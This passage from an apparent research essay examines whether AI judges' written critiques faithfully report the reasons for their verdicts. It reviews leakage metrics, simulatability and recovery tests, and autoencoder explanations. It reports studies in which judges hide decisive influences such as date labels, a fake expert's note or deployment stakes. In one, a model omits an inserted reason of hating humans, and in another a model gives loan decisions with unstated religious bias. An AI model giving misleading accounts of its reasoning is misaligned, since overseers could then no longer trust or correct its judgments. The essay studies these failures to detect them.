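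But LAS doesn't remove leakage from the leaking group. A critique containing only "this fails" would still raise accuracy in that group from 70% to 100%. And if every critique leaks, as may well happen when judges state their verdicts, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, took a different approach. They compared each explanation with a vacuous one, a sentence that merely combines the question and the answer. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous explanation was "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." For the trip answer, it might be "The answer of 2 h 25 min for this trip fails." If $b$ is the vacuous critique, one model, $g'$, predicts the verdict from $b$, another model, $g$, predicts it from $b$ and the real critique, and the score is

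$$\text{REV}=\log g(v\mid c,b)-\log g'(v\mid b).$$

If the real critique raises the probability of the true verdict from 0.60 to 0.90, REV is 0.41 nats. A critique that only repeats the verdict should add nothing, because $b$ already contains the verdict. In tests on common-sense questions, REV scored vacuous explanations low, whereas LAS scored them high.

The weakness is that $b$ contains the verdict. A good model should be able to predict the verdict from $b$ almost with certainty, and if $g'$ gives the true verdict a probability of 0.99, even a perfect critique can't score more than about 0.01 nats. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, raised this objection and tried instead to remove the words that reveal the answer. First, they trained a very simple model to guess the answer from the explanation alone, and noted which words it relied on. Those words probably reveal the answer,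 because a model that simple can't follow reasoning. Next, another model rewrote the passages containing those words to suit each possible answer. Finally, they trained the evaluating model on all the versions, penalizing it for using anything that differed between them. The score is how much the explanation still raises the log probability of the answer.

The comparison of the measures used yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The good explanations listed relevant facts, including that people can ride horses. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

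| Explanation | RORA | REV | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 |
| Relevant facts and a statement of the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | Undefined |
| Question and answer combined | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 |
| Statement of the answer alone | 0.038 | 0.147 | Undefined |

Only RORA ranked both sets of facts above both empty explanations. REV scored the bare answer highest of all.

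Critiques would be harder to clean up than these explanations, because the reason for a verdict often implies the verdict. If we delete "The last step is wrong" from critique A, we are left with "From 16:10 to 16:45 is 35 minutes, but the answer counts 25". A reader can still infer that the answer failed, and a good reason should make that possible. If we delete "inaccurate" from critique B, nothing useful remains.

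REV and RORA also measure how well an explanation supports an answer. Jiang and colleagues used the correct answers rather than a model's own. A judge that fails answers for being short could write critique A and still get an excellent score. Correcting for leakage makes the forward test harder to pass by repetition, but it doesn't show whether the stated reason influenced the judge.

### Testing predictions on new cases

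The counterfactual form avoids most leakage, because a critique of one output doesn't normally contain the verdict on another. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this form to written explanations. In one example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said that pork belly was not hard to find.

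They defined an explanation's precision as the share of such predictions that turn out right, counting only the new questions that the explanation helps to answer. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with people's ratings of how plausible the explanation was, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against using human approval to measure faithfulness.

Precision alone doesn't show how much the explanation helped, since the reader might have guessed correctly without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compared readers' accuracy with the explanation, $A_1$, and without it, $A_0$. They divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible and called the result normalized simulatability gain:

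$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is $0.09/0.30=0.30$, so the explanation eliminated 30% of the reader's errors. A negative gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made binary decisions about short case descriptions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained each decision. The researchers drew 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. Five models, four of them from the 18, acted as readers. They saw a model's decision on one case in a pair, with or without its explanation, and predicted its decision on the other.

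Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

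Mayne and colleagues classed between 5% and 15% of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing them. Some of those readers would presumably have been wrong anyway, so the figure probably overestimates the harm the explanations did.

If a model gives different answers between runs, that also limits how well anyone can predict it. For Qwen3-32B, a reader who always knew the model's most common answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, while the explanations achieved 36%. Inconsistency therefore accounts for only part of the shortfall. A tester should calculate the same ceiling for an AI judge. If the judge gives its usual verdict only 85% of the time and readers are right 70% of the time without a critique, the largest possible gain is 50%, which makes a gain of 30% look much better.

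### Whose reasons help the reader?

A positive gain doesn't prove that an explanation reports the model's own reasons. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that had made the same decision. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. Across the five families tested, the replacement explanations retained roughly 88% to 95% of the gain.

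They take the remaining difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. That may be right, and the difference was statistically significant in every family. But most of the benefit came from reasons that another capable model would also have given. Those reasons may still be true, since models with similar training may decide in similar ways. We can't tell from the gain whether the model reported its reasons or made the same reasonable guess an outsider would.

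Results were worse on more varied behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected responses to prompts drawn mainly from real chat conversations. An AI agent then edited each prompt, collected 30 new responses and measured whether the behaviour had changed. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a function whose parameters were called "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 responses.

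In Karvonen and colleagues' study, reader models saw a conversation, with or without the explained model's account of its behaviour, and predicted whether a given edit would change that behaviour. Explanations from two Qwen models did not improve the predictions of any reader, from the small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Mayne and colleagues had found a 29% gain with one of the two, Qwen3-8B, although Karvonen and colleagues ran it with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

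Karvonen and colleagues also trained the two models on the results of such experiments to see if their explanations would improve. The new explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. Three tools that read a model's internal activity didn't help readers either.

The difference in tasks seems the most likely reason the two studies conflict. The case descriptions contained a short list of features, any of which could plausibly matter. The chat study deliberately selected strange behaviour with causes that were often hard to guess. A judge's routine decision on a yes-or-no criterion is probably more like the case descriptions. People most need explanations of surprising verdicts, but a surprising verdict on a long essay is probably more like the strange chat responses.

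### Readers who solve the task themselves

Strong readers usually gain less from explanations because they need less help. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested predictions of models' answers to yes-or-no general knowledge questions. Explanations raised a weaker reader's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger reader's by about 15. In Mayne and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9% when Qwen3-32B was the reader, but only from 79.4% to 84.2% when Gemini 3 Flash was. The normalized gains are 0.34 and 0.23, so normalizing narrows the gap between the readers but doesn't close it.

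A reader may hardly use the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the decisions of text classifiers on tasks such as sorting film reviews by sentiment and biographies by occupation. The researchers chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A reader who ignored the classifier and always gave the correct label for each text would therefore score 50%.

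On several datasets, readers scored above 70% at predicting the classifier's decisions when they saw only the task and the category names. To do this, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, apparently because they found the same texts confusing. Adding explanations changed few predictions and improved scores only slightly. The gains were clearest on emotion labels that are hard to tell apart, such as "anger" and "annoyance", where readers did less well by solving the task themselves.

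Replacing the category names with codes such as "Class_0" can stop readers from solving the task themselves, but an explanation can then score well by revealing what the codes mean. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a baseline that only linked each code to its category, for example "Class_0" to "surgeon". The baseline contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it scored higher than all the real concept-based explanations, which describe a decision in terms of themes the classifier has learned. The readers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step. Larger readers might make better use of the explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task without them.

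An explanation can help a reader predict a model's answer by doing the reader's work. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked small models two questions about the same passage. The reader saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other. Reasoning that the model wrote before answering raised the share of exact predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written afterwards raised it by only 3 to 4.

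Much of the larger improvement came from information about the passage. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and the new question was when the Eastern office was founded. Leakage can therefore also occur in the counterfactual form if the two cases overlap.

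Critique A could produce the same effect. It contains the correct figure of 35 minutes, so a reader who is bad at arithmetic could use it to mark new versions of the trip answer. The reader's predictions about the duration judge would improve, even though the reader had mainly learned about the trip.

### How close these experiments are to AI judges

In most of these experiments, the model being explained wasn't a judge. The work on LAS, REV and RORA concerned answers to questions and relations between sentences, and Mayne and colleagues studied decisions about case descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues explained chat responses, and Poché and colleagues explained text classifiers. Hong and Roth call the reader an "LLM judge" in both of their papers, but the models they explained were answering questions.

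The experiment closest to AI judging is by Chen, Zhong and colleagues. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read a post and two responses, chose the response that people would prefer, and explained the choice. Language models then wrote up to six new cases for each explanation, and GPT-4 used the explanation to predict the original model's choices in those cases. Precision was 85% to 86% for GPT-3.5's explanations and 92% to 93% for GPT-4's. Whether the model wrote the explanation before or after choosing made little difference.

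These high figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because the experiment had no readers without explanations. A precision of 93% is a normalized gain of 0.30 if readers would have been right 90% of the time anyway, but 0.77 if they would have been right 70% of the time. The experiment used GPT-4 as the reader because people's predictions agreed only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Both models being explained are obsolete, so the experiment is more useful as a design than as evidence about current judges.

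To apply that design to a judge, the tester should include many outputs that the judge got wrong. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time. A reader who ignores the critiques and marks every output correctly will predict 90% of the judge's verdicts, so the critiques can improve that score by at most 10 percentage points. If the judge got half the test outputs wrong, the same reader will score only 50%.

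### Using the same controls in a recovery test

Recovery tests already need a control in which the reader sees the prompt but no critique, and the normalized gain is a simple way to report the result. If a reader finds the wrong figure in 20% of outputs without critiques and 84% with them, the gain is $0.64/0.80=0.80$. This makes it easier to compare tasks where guessing is easy with tasks where it is hard.

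Strong readers can also guess the output in a recovery test without using the critique. A leading model that knows the trip answer failed may guess that it was off by ten minutes, because such errors are common. The tester can make this less likely by choosing outputs with unusual errors, just as Poché and colleagues chose cases that the classifier got wrong.

Any recovery test should include a plain copy of the output as a baseline, to show how much the test's ranking rewards copying. This is the counterpart of the baseline that revealed the category names.

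Swapping in another model's explanation is less useful in a recovery test than in a simulatability test, where it can show whether a judge's own critique contains information about its decisions that an outsider couldn't supply. Any careful model that has read the trip answer can report that the answer includes 25 minutes instead of 35. That model's critique should allow recovery just as well as the judge's, even if the two models reached their verdicts for different reasons.

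## Cases in which recovery and faithfulness come apart

A critique can be faithful, in that it gives the judge's real reason, and still not help anyone reconstruct the output. This makes the recovery test unfair to honest judges. A more serious problem is that a reader can reconstruct an output perfectly from a critique that omits the real reason. Experimenters have often changed AI judges' verdicts by altering something outside the output, such as a label giving the output's date, and then found that the critiques didn't mention it.

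### Faithful critiques that fail the test

Suppose a judge fails a 3,000-word engineering report because one calculation treats a load in pounds as kilograms, and the critique gives that reason. If nothing else affected the verdict, the critique is completely faithful. But it describes only one line of the report, and a reader would have to invent the rest, so any score based on the whole text will be low. Similarly, with the 16 possible outputs, a critique that gave the entire basis for the verdict still left eight to choose from.

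Complaints about something missing can help the reader even less. If the judge fails the report because it doesn't name the person who checked the calculations, the reader learns only that the name is absent. How far that narrows the possibilities depends on how common the omission is. The complaint gives the reader $-\log_2 0.95$, or 0.07 bits, if 95% of reports written for this prompt leave out the name, and 4.3 bits if only 5% do. The critique is equally faithful in both cases, so the recovery score partly depends on what other reports are like.

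A judge with a holistic rubric may base its mark on an overall impression. A faithful critique of an essay might then be "This reads as a list of facts instead of an argument." A reader who tried to reconstruct the essay from this critique would probably make different points in a different order. The judge could get a higher recovery score by blaming a particular paragraph for the mark, but that critique would be less faithful if no single paragraph made the difference.

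Several candidate answers can share the same fault. If four of five candidate answers to the trip question count 25 minutes instead of 35, critique A describes all four equally well, and a reader can pick the right one only a quarter of the time. In general, if $m$ candidates share the fault and the critique mentions nothing else, the best possible accuracy is $1/m$.

Recovery may also fail because the reader isn't good enough. For example, the critique "The proof divides both sides by $a-b$, which is zero" identifies a specific mistake, but a reader who doesn't know algebra would learn little from it. This problem is easier to solve than the others because the tester can find a better reader.

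### Asking only about features that affected the verdict

A defender of the test can answer most of these cases by asking the reader to recover less of the output. For the engineering report, the reader would only have to say what was wrong with the load. For the missing name, the reader would only have to say whether the report identified a checker. For the trip, any of the four answers that count 25 minutes would be a correct match. With a competent reader, nearly all the faithful critiques above would then pass. The overall impression is an exception, because it is hard to turn into a question that doesn't suggest its own answer.

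As in the original argument for the test, someone must then know in advance which features affected the verdict. A rubric lists features that should matter, but some of them may not affect the verdict, and features outside the rubric may. The tester can't rely on the judge's own account to identify them, because that account is what the tester is trying to check.

The reasons judges usually give can also mislead. In one experiment in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, eight models and model settings scored 100 artificial prompts for risk and named the three factors that had most influenced each score. Jailbreak attempts, which try to make a model ignore its safety rules, were the factor most often named when present. But harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the scores more, both when the researchers removed them and when they removed the other risks instead. A tester who wrote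 questions about the most commonly cited reason would have focused on the wrong factor.

The remaining option is to edit the output and rerun the judge. With ten features that might matter and 20 runs after each edit, changing one feature at a time takes 200 runs. The tester should also change features in pairs, which takes another 900 runs, because two faults can each be enough for a fail, and fixing only one of them would then leave the verdict unchanged. Once the tester knows which features mattered, a recovery test adds only a check on whether readers can understand the critique.

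One compromise is to run these experiments on only a few hundred outputs, learn which features usually determine the judge's verdicts, and ask readers about those features on thousands of other outputs. This works only if the judge is consistent. It will be least reliable for unusual verdicts, which are often the ones people most want explained.

### Recovery without the judge's reasons

Critique C, which quotes the whole trip answer and adds that it is too brief, shows that copying is enough for perfect recovery. Research on image classifiers has produced a mathematically proved example of something similar. Guided backpropagation is a method that traces a classifier's score for a class, such as "tabby cat", back through the network to make a picture of the pixels that supposedly mattered. The pictures are sharp and easy to interpret. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation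 for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a three-layer network with random weights and enough filters, the picture for class $k$ is approximately the input image $x$ itself:

$$s_k(x)\approx x\quad\text{for every class }k.$$

A viewer could recover the input almost perfectly from this "explanation" but could not learn from it why the network preferred one class to another, since the picture is the same for all of them. Nie and colleagues found that the picture also hardly changed with the class in a trained network. A simpler method that uses the network's true gradient gave much noisier pictures that did change with the class.

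The same check would work on critiques. If a judge marks an essay once for grammar and once for argument but writes almost the same critique both times, the critiques probably describe the essay more than they explain the marks.

A prompt that nearly determines the output also makes recovery easy. If the task is to translate "Guten Morgen", a reader will write "Good morning" whatever the critique contains. The control with no critique reveals this problem, but not a subtler version of it. Suppose a question is true or false, models get it wrong half the time, and the critique consists of "This is wrong." A reader who knows the right answer can name the output with certainty, compared with 50% accuracy without the critique. The critique gives no reason for its verdict, but its contribution to recovery falls to zero only in the control where the reader already knows the verdict.

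Accurate remarks that had no influence on the verdict are harder to detect, because the critique can be specific, correct and relevant. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) looked for unstated influences on models' decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Two of the loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Its explanations discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, as an insurmountable problem in the rejection and an acceptable weakness in the approval. A reader could recover the ratio from either explanation, but it can't account for the different decisions because it was identical in both applications.

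Over 2,500 applications, the model's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. The effect is small, so religion made no difference in most applications, and the financial reasons may have been the real ones in those cases. A reader can't identify those applications from the explanations.

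Information can also be present inside a judge without affecting its decision. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activity of 64 open-weight evaluators. The classifiers could often identify which answer people preferred, even when the judge had chosen the other one. It is still unknown whether the judges used that information.

A feature that drove the verdict can appear in the reconstruction even if it never appears in the critique, as length did with the judge that fails short answers. Tapwal and colleagues produced a related case by padding one of two summaries with redundant text. The verdicts of five small judge models moved towards the padded summary by 4 to 11 percentage points, and 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that fitted the padding. A judge may reward length but cite "detail" in its critique. A reader told that the summary was detailed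 will then write a long one, reproducing the decisive feature without learning that length mattered more than content.

Length is a weaker example than it used to be. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five judge models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Padding the better of two answers made all five more likely to choose the other one, even though they were told to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, had rewarded padding. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no length bias in judges that marked exam answers against a rubric.

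Emotional tone and invented citations still affected the 2026 judges about as much as they affected older ones. A reader rebuilding the answer from the critique is less likely to make it angry by accident than to make it short by accident. If the critique doesn't mention the tone, the rebuilt answer will probably be neutral, and the judge may then give it a different verdict, which would at least show that something was missing from the critique.

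### Causes outside the judged output

A judge's prompt contains more than the task and the output. It may include a label saying who wrote the answer, the position of the answer in a pair, some marked examples or a note from an earlier reviewer. Call all of this $z$, so that the verdict of a consistent judge is

$$v=J(x,y,z).$$

Suppose changing $z$ changes the verdict while $x$ and $y$ stay the same. A reader who recovers $y$ perfectly from both critiques gets the same text twice, so neither the recovered text nor the perfect recovery score can explain why the verdicts differ.

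Marioriyad and colleagues tested this with six judge models, using 100 pairs of texts from ELI5, which contains simple explanations of factual topics, and 100 pairs from LitBench, which contains creative writing. The judges chose the better text in each pair and gave a short reason. In the recency test, the prompt stated that one text was from 2025 and the other from 1950. The researchers had invented these dates, and they ran each pair again with the dates swapped.

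The table gives results for five of the judges. "Shift" is how much more often, in percentage points, the judge chose the first text when that text was labeled 2025 than when it was labeled 1950. "Mentions" is the share of all written reasons that referred to the date.

| Judge | ELI5 shift | ELI5 mentions | LitBench shift | LitBench mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
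| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest shift, 71 points on LitBench, and never mentioned the dates. GPT-4o's shift of 30 points on ELI5 means at least 30 of its 100 verdicts changed with the label. Its reasons may have described the explanations accurately and in detail, but none mentioned the date.

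Qwen's 57% is harder to interpret because it is an average over all of Qwen's reasons, so we can't tell how many of the mentions came from cases where the date changed the verdict. A mention also doesn't show that a label affected the verdict. When the labels gave the writer's ethnicity, Qwen referred to them in 46% of its ELI5 reasons, but its choices shifted by only 3 points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs. Anyone who trusted those reasons might have concluded that Qwen was biased when it apparently wasn't.

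The type of task also strongly affected what Qwen mentioned in its reasons. Its recency shift was almost as large on LitBench as on ELI5, but it mentioned the date far less often on LitBench. When the labels described the writer as educated or uneducated, its LitBench choices shifted by 74 points, but only 13% of its reasons mentioned education.

Tapwal and colleagues studied what happens to explanations when the verdict stays the same. They built a set of 1,000 summaries and used judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most comparisons, the same model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little real difference between them. The judges saw each pair without labels, with labels attributing each summary to a language model or an older summarising program, with those labels swapped, and with credible-looking labels that contained no information.

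For pairs where the verdict was the same with and without labels, Tapwal and colleagues report that the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Taken at face value, the judges rewrote almost everything. But the formula they give for the change is

$$\delta=\frac{1-\cos(e_1,e_2)}{2},$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are numerical representations of the two explanations and the cosine runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. A change of 0.75 would require a cosine of −0.5, which would be extraordinary for two explanations of the same choice between the same summaries. The figures may really be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set threshold, which the paper also defines. Even then, any change to a prompt is likely to alter the wording of the reply. The result is good evidence that the wording was unstable, but not that the stated reasons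 were false.

Tapwal and colleagues also measured whether the explanation's language fitted the label. An explanation scored 1 if it was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label, and 0 otherwise. When the verdict was unchanged, scores averaged about 0.43 for Mistral-7B, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.10 or less for the other three models. An explanation that ignored the labels could get either score, so these figures mean little without comparing them with scores for explanations written when there were no labels.

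Their results on verdicts are easier to interpret. When the judges saw the correct labels after judging with swapped ones, they changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries hadn't changed. Making the judges record their evidence first reduced this to between 5% and 22%.

The outside cause can also be a stated consequence of the verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave three judges 1,520 answers to label as safe or unsafe, and added a sentence to the prompt about what would happen to the model that wrote the answers. The largest effect was on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. When told that high scores would lead to the answering model's deployment to millions of users, this judge labelled 23.3% of one set of subtly harmful answers unsafe, down from 33.1%.

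A keyword search found no reference to such consequences in 4,560 reasoning traces from the DeepSeek-R1 judge. The added sentence didn't change most of the verdicts, so there was no reason to mention it in most of those traces. But the search also found no mention in the cases where the sentence did change the verdict. Gupta and colleagues included some paraphrases in the search, but it could still have missed indirect references.

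### Current judges

The judges in these three experiments are old, and newer models resist some of the same cues. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of two answers to each of 439 questions. After subtracting the share of verdicts that changed when the judge saw an identical prompt twice, they found that the swap changed 37% of verdicts by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% by GPT-4o, but at most 6% by any of the five 2026 models. The newer judges also showed no clear bias towards answers said to be preferred by most people or written by a famous model. The study didn't examine the judges' explanations, so we don't know whether they mention order in the few cases where it still affects the verdict.

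A note claiming that an expert disagrees can overturn a judge's correct verdict even when the judge has tools for checking the work. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to evaluate the work of AI agents. Each judge first evaluated the work three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks. Every judge changed some correct verdicts on every set.

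In one case, an agent had to move a 200-row database. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, and it passed the work. When the prompt included the expert's note, the judge confirmed the same fact but failed the work.

Brown and colleagues used a panel of three models, including one of the judges, Claude Opus 4.7, to compare the judges' behaviour with and without the note. In 67% of the harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, the judge made similar checks, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it to agree with the note. The two open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped checking too soon.

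The Claude reversals show how recovery can succeed without faithfulness. A critique that described the checks would let a reader recover the most important facts about the work, including the 200 rows, even though the verdict came from the note. Brown and colleagues didn't measure how often the judges named the note as a reason, so some of the critiques may have been faithful. Following such a note isn't always a mistake, since it corrected Sonnet 4.6 in 30% of the cases where the model had originally been wrong. A faithful critique would mention the note whether the resulting verdict was right or wrong.

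The examples in a judge's instructions can influence its verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that a yes-or-no judge accepted far more responses when most of the marked examples were answered "yes", but a majority of "no" examples had little effect. A judge is unlikely to mention the balance of its examples in a critique, and a reader could not infer it from the output.

### Human reports of reasons

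*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes two well-known psychology studies that found similar behaviour in people. In a study published in 1977 by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people instead gave reasons based on differences that didn't exist. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many who missed a swap confidently explained a choice they had never made, a phenomenon called choice blindness.

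Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people who compared pairs of AI answers. On 200 trials, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, presented it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They missed 91% of the swaps. In one trial, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the rejected answer for a detail that only it contained, about how bright the object is compared with the moon and the sun. A reader in a matching test would easily match that justification to the rejected answer, so the match would succeed even though the participant had chosen the other answer.

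Wu also told fifteen AI judges that they had chosen the opposite of their actual answer. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but for some judges this depended on having their earlier reasons in the conversation. When the conversation contained only the earlier choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5% with its reasons included. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 first rejected an answer as unhelpful and repetitive. When the experimenter told DeepSeek-V3 that it had preferred this answer, the model called it focused and clear.

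Some reported reasons do match the decision, however. Several of Wu's participants did not notice a swap but still gave reasons that fitted their original answer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) found both patterns in language models. A model would justify whichever option it had picked, but if its prompt had already supplied a choice and a reason, it later gave that reason.

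A model may be more likely to report a reason when the reason is acceptable. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted reasons into the private reasoning of three models. For example, a model listing great scientists might find in its reasoning that it should leave out Einstein because pseudoscientists had misused his name, or because it hated humans. The researchers then asked the model why Einstein was missing. Across 50 such questions, Qwen3-235B gave the inserted reason 70.9% of the time when it was plausible and 17.9% when it was hatred of humans. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 14.2% and 1.0%. An AI judge might similarly fail to report that it had relied on an author label, though the models in this study weren't judging anything.

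The prompt-risk experiment in *Necessary or Sufficient?* measured how well judges' stated reasons matched their decisions. On average, the judges' rankings of their three chosen factors correlated at 0.43 with the effect of removing each factor and at 0.58 with the effect of keeping only that factor. But in 25.8% of cases, removing a factor the judge hadn't named affected the score more than removing one it had. When the researchers instead kept one factor at a time, an unnamed factor had a larger effect than a named one in 8.9% of cases. Each prompt contained only three or four risk factors, so there was seldom more than one unnamed factor.

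## What training explanations for reconstruction rewards

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for training models to write explanations from which a language model's internal state can be reconstructed. It is the best-studied case of judging explanations this way, although the test was to recover an internal state, not a judged output. Training made the explanations more informative, but most of their specific claims were false or unsupported, and in some models the share of such claims grew as reconstruction improved.

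### How a natural language autoencoder works

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The activation encodes some of what the model has computed about the text so far, but people can't read it directly. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, uses two modified copies of the model under study to translate an activation into English and back.

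The verbalizer is a full copy of the model. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation, $h$, and contains that activation where a word's numerical representation would normally go. The verbalizer writes an explanation, $z$, that is a few short paragraphs long. The reconstructor is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the explanation and produces an estimate, $\hat h$, of the original activation.

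In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit several times, though the model had not yet written its own line, which ended in "rabbit". The explanation also quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

During training, the verbalizer's reward for an explanation is the negative squared error of the reconstruction:

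$$r(h,z)=-\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2.$$

For the open models in the study, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reconstructor learns to estimate each activation more accurately from the same explanations, which nobody labels as true or false.

This reward doesn't require the explanations to be in English, or even to make sense. Two other parts of the procedure keep them readable. Before the main training, both copies get a warm start on descriptions, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a model might be attending to at a given point in a text. The main training then includes a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's word choices drift from those it learned in the warm start. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

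Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

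FVE doesn't measure how much of an explanation is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an NLA whose warm start used deliberately implausible descriptions. Its FVE was 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a standard NLA, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard NLA.

### What the score responds to

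Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from explanations one at a time to find out which parts the reconstructor uses. A smaller model had already checked each claim against the text that produced the activation. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. For example, an explanation of a passage about Korean historical records included a false claim naming a chronicle that the passage didn't mention, but the claim still indicated the right subject.

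Both patterns were noisy, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim. They also expected that training might reduce false claims, since true claims help reconstruction more, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the explanations and put less trust in details.

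Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. The test used a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The NLA's explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction. Replacing a claim made a noticeable difference to the score for only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims tested. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

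Paraphrasing the explanations hardly affected the score, but masking their content words made it collapse. The score seems to depend mostly on the general subject, so it can be high even when important details are wrong, as word overlap was for one reconstruction of the trip answer. The reconstructor is only part of the reason, since many of the specific facts were barely present in the activation. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read information directly from activations, recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the gist.

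### More information and more false claims

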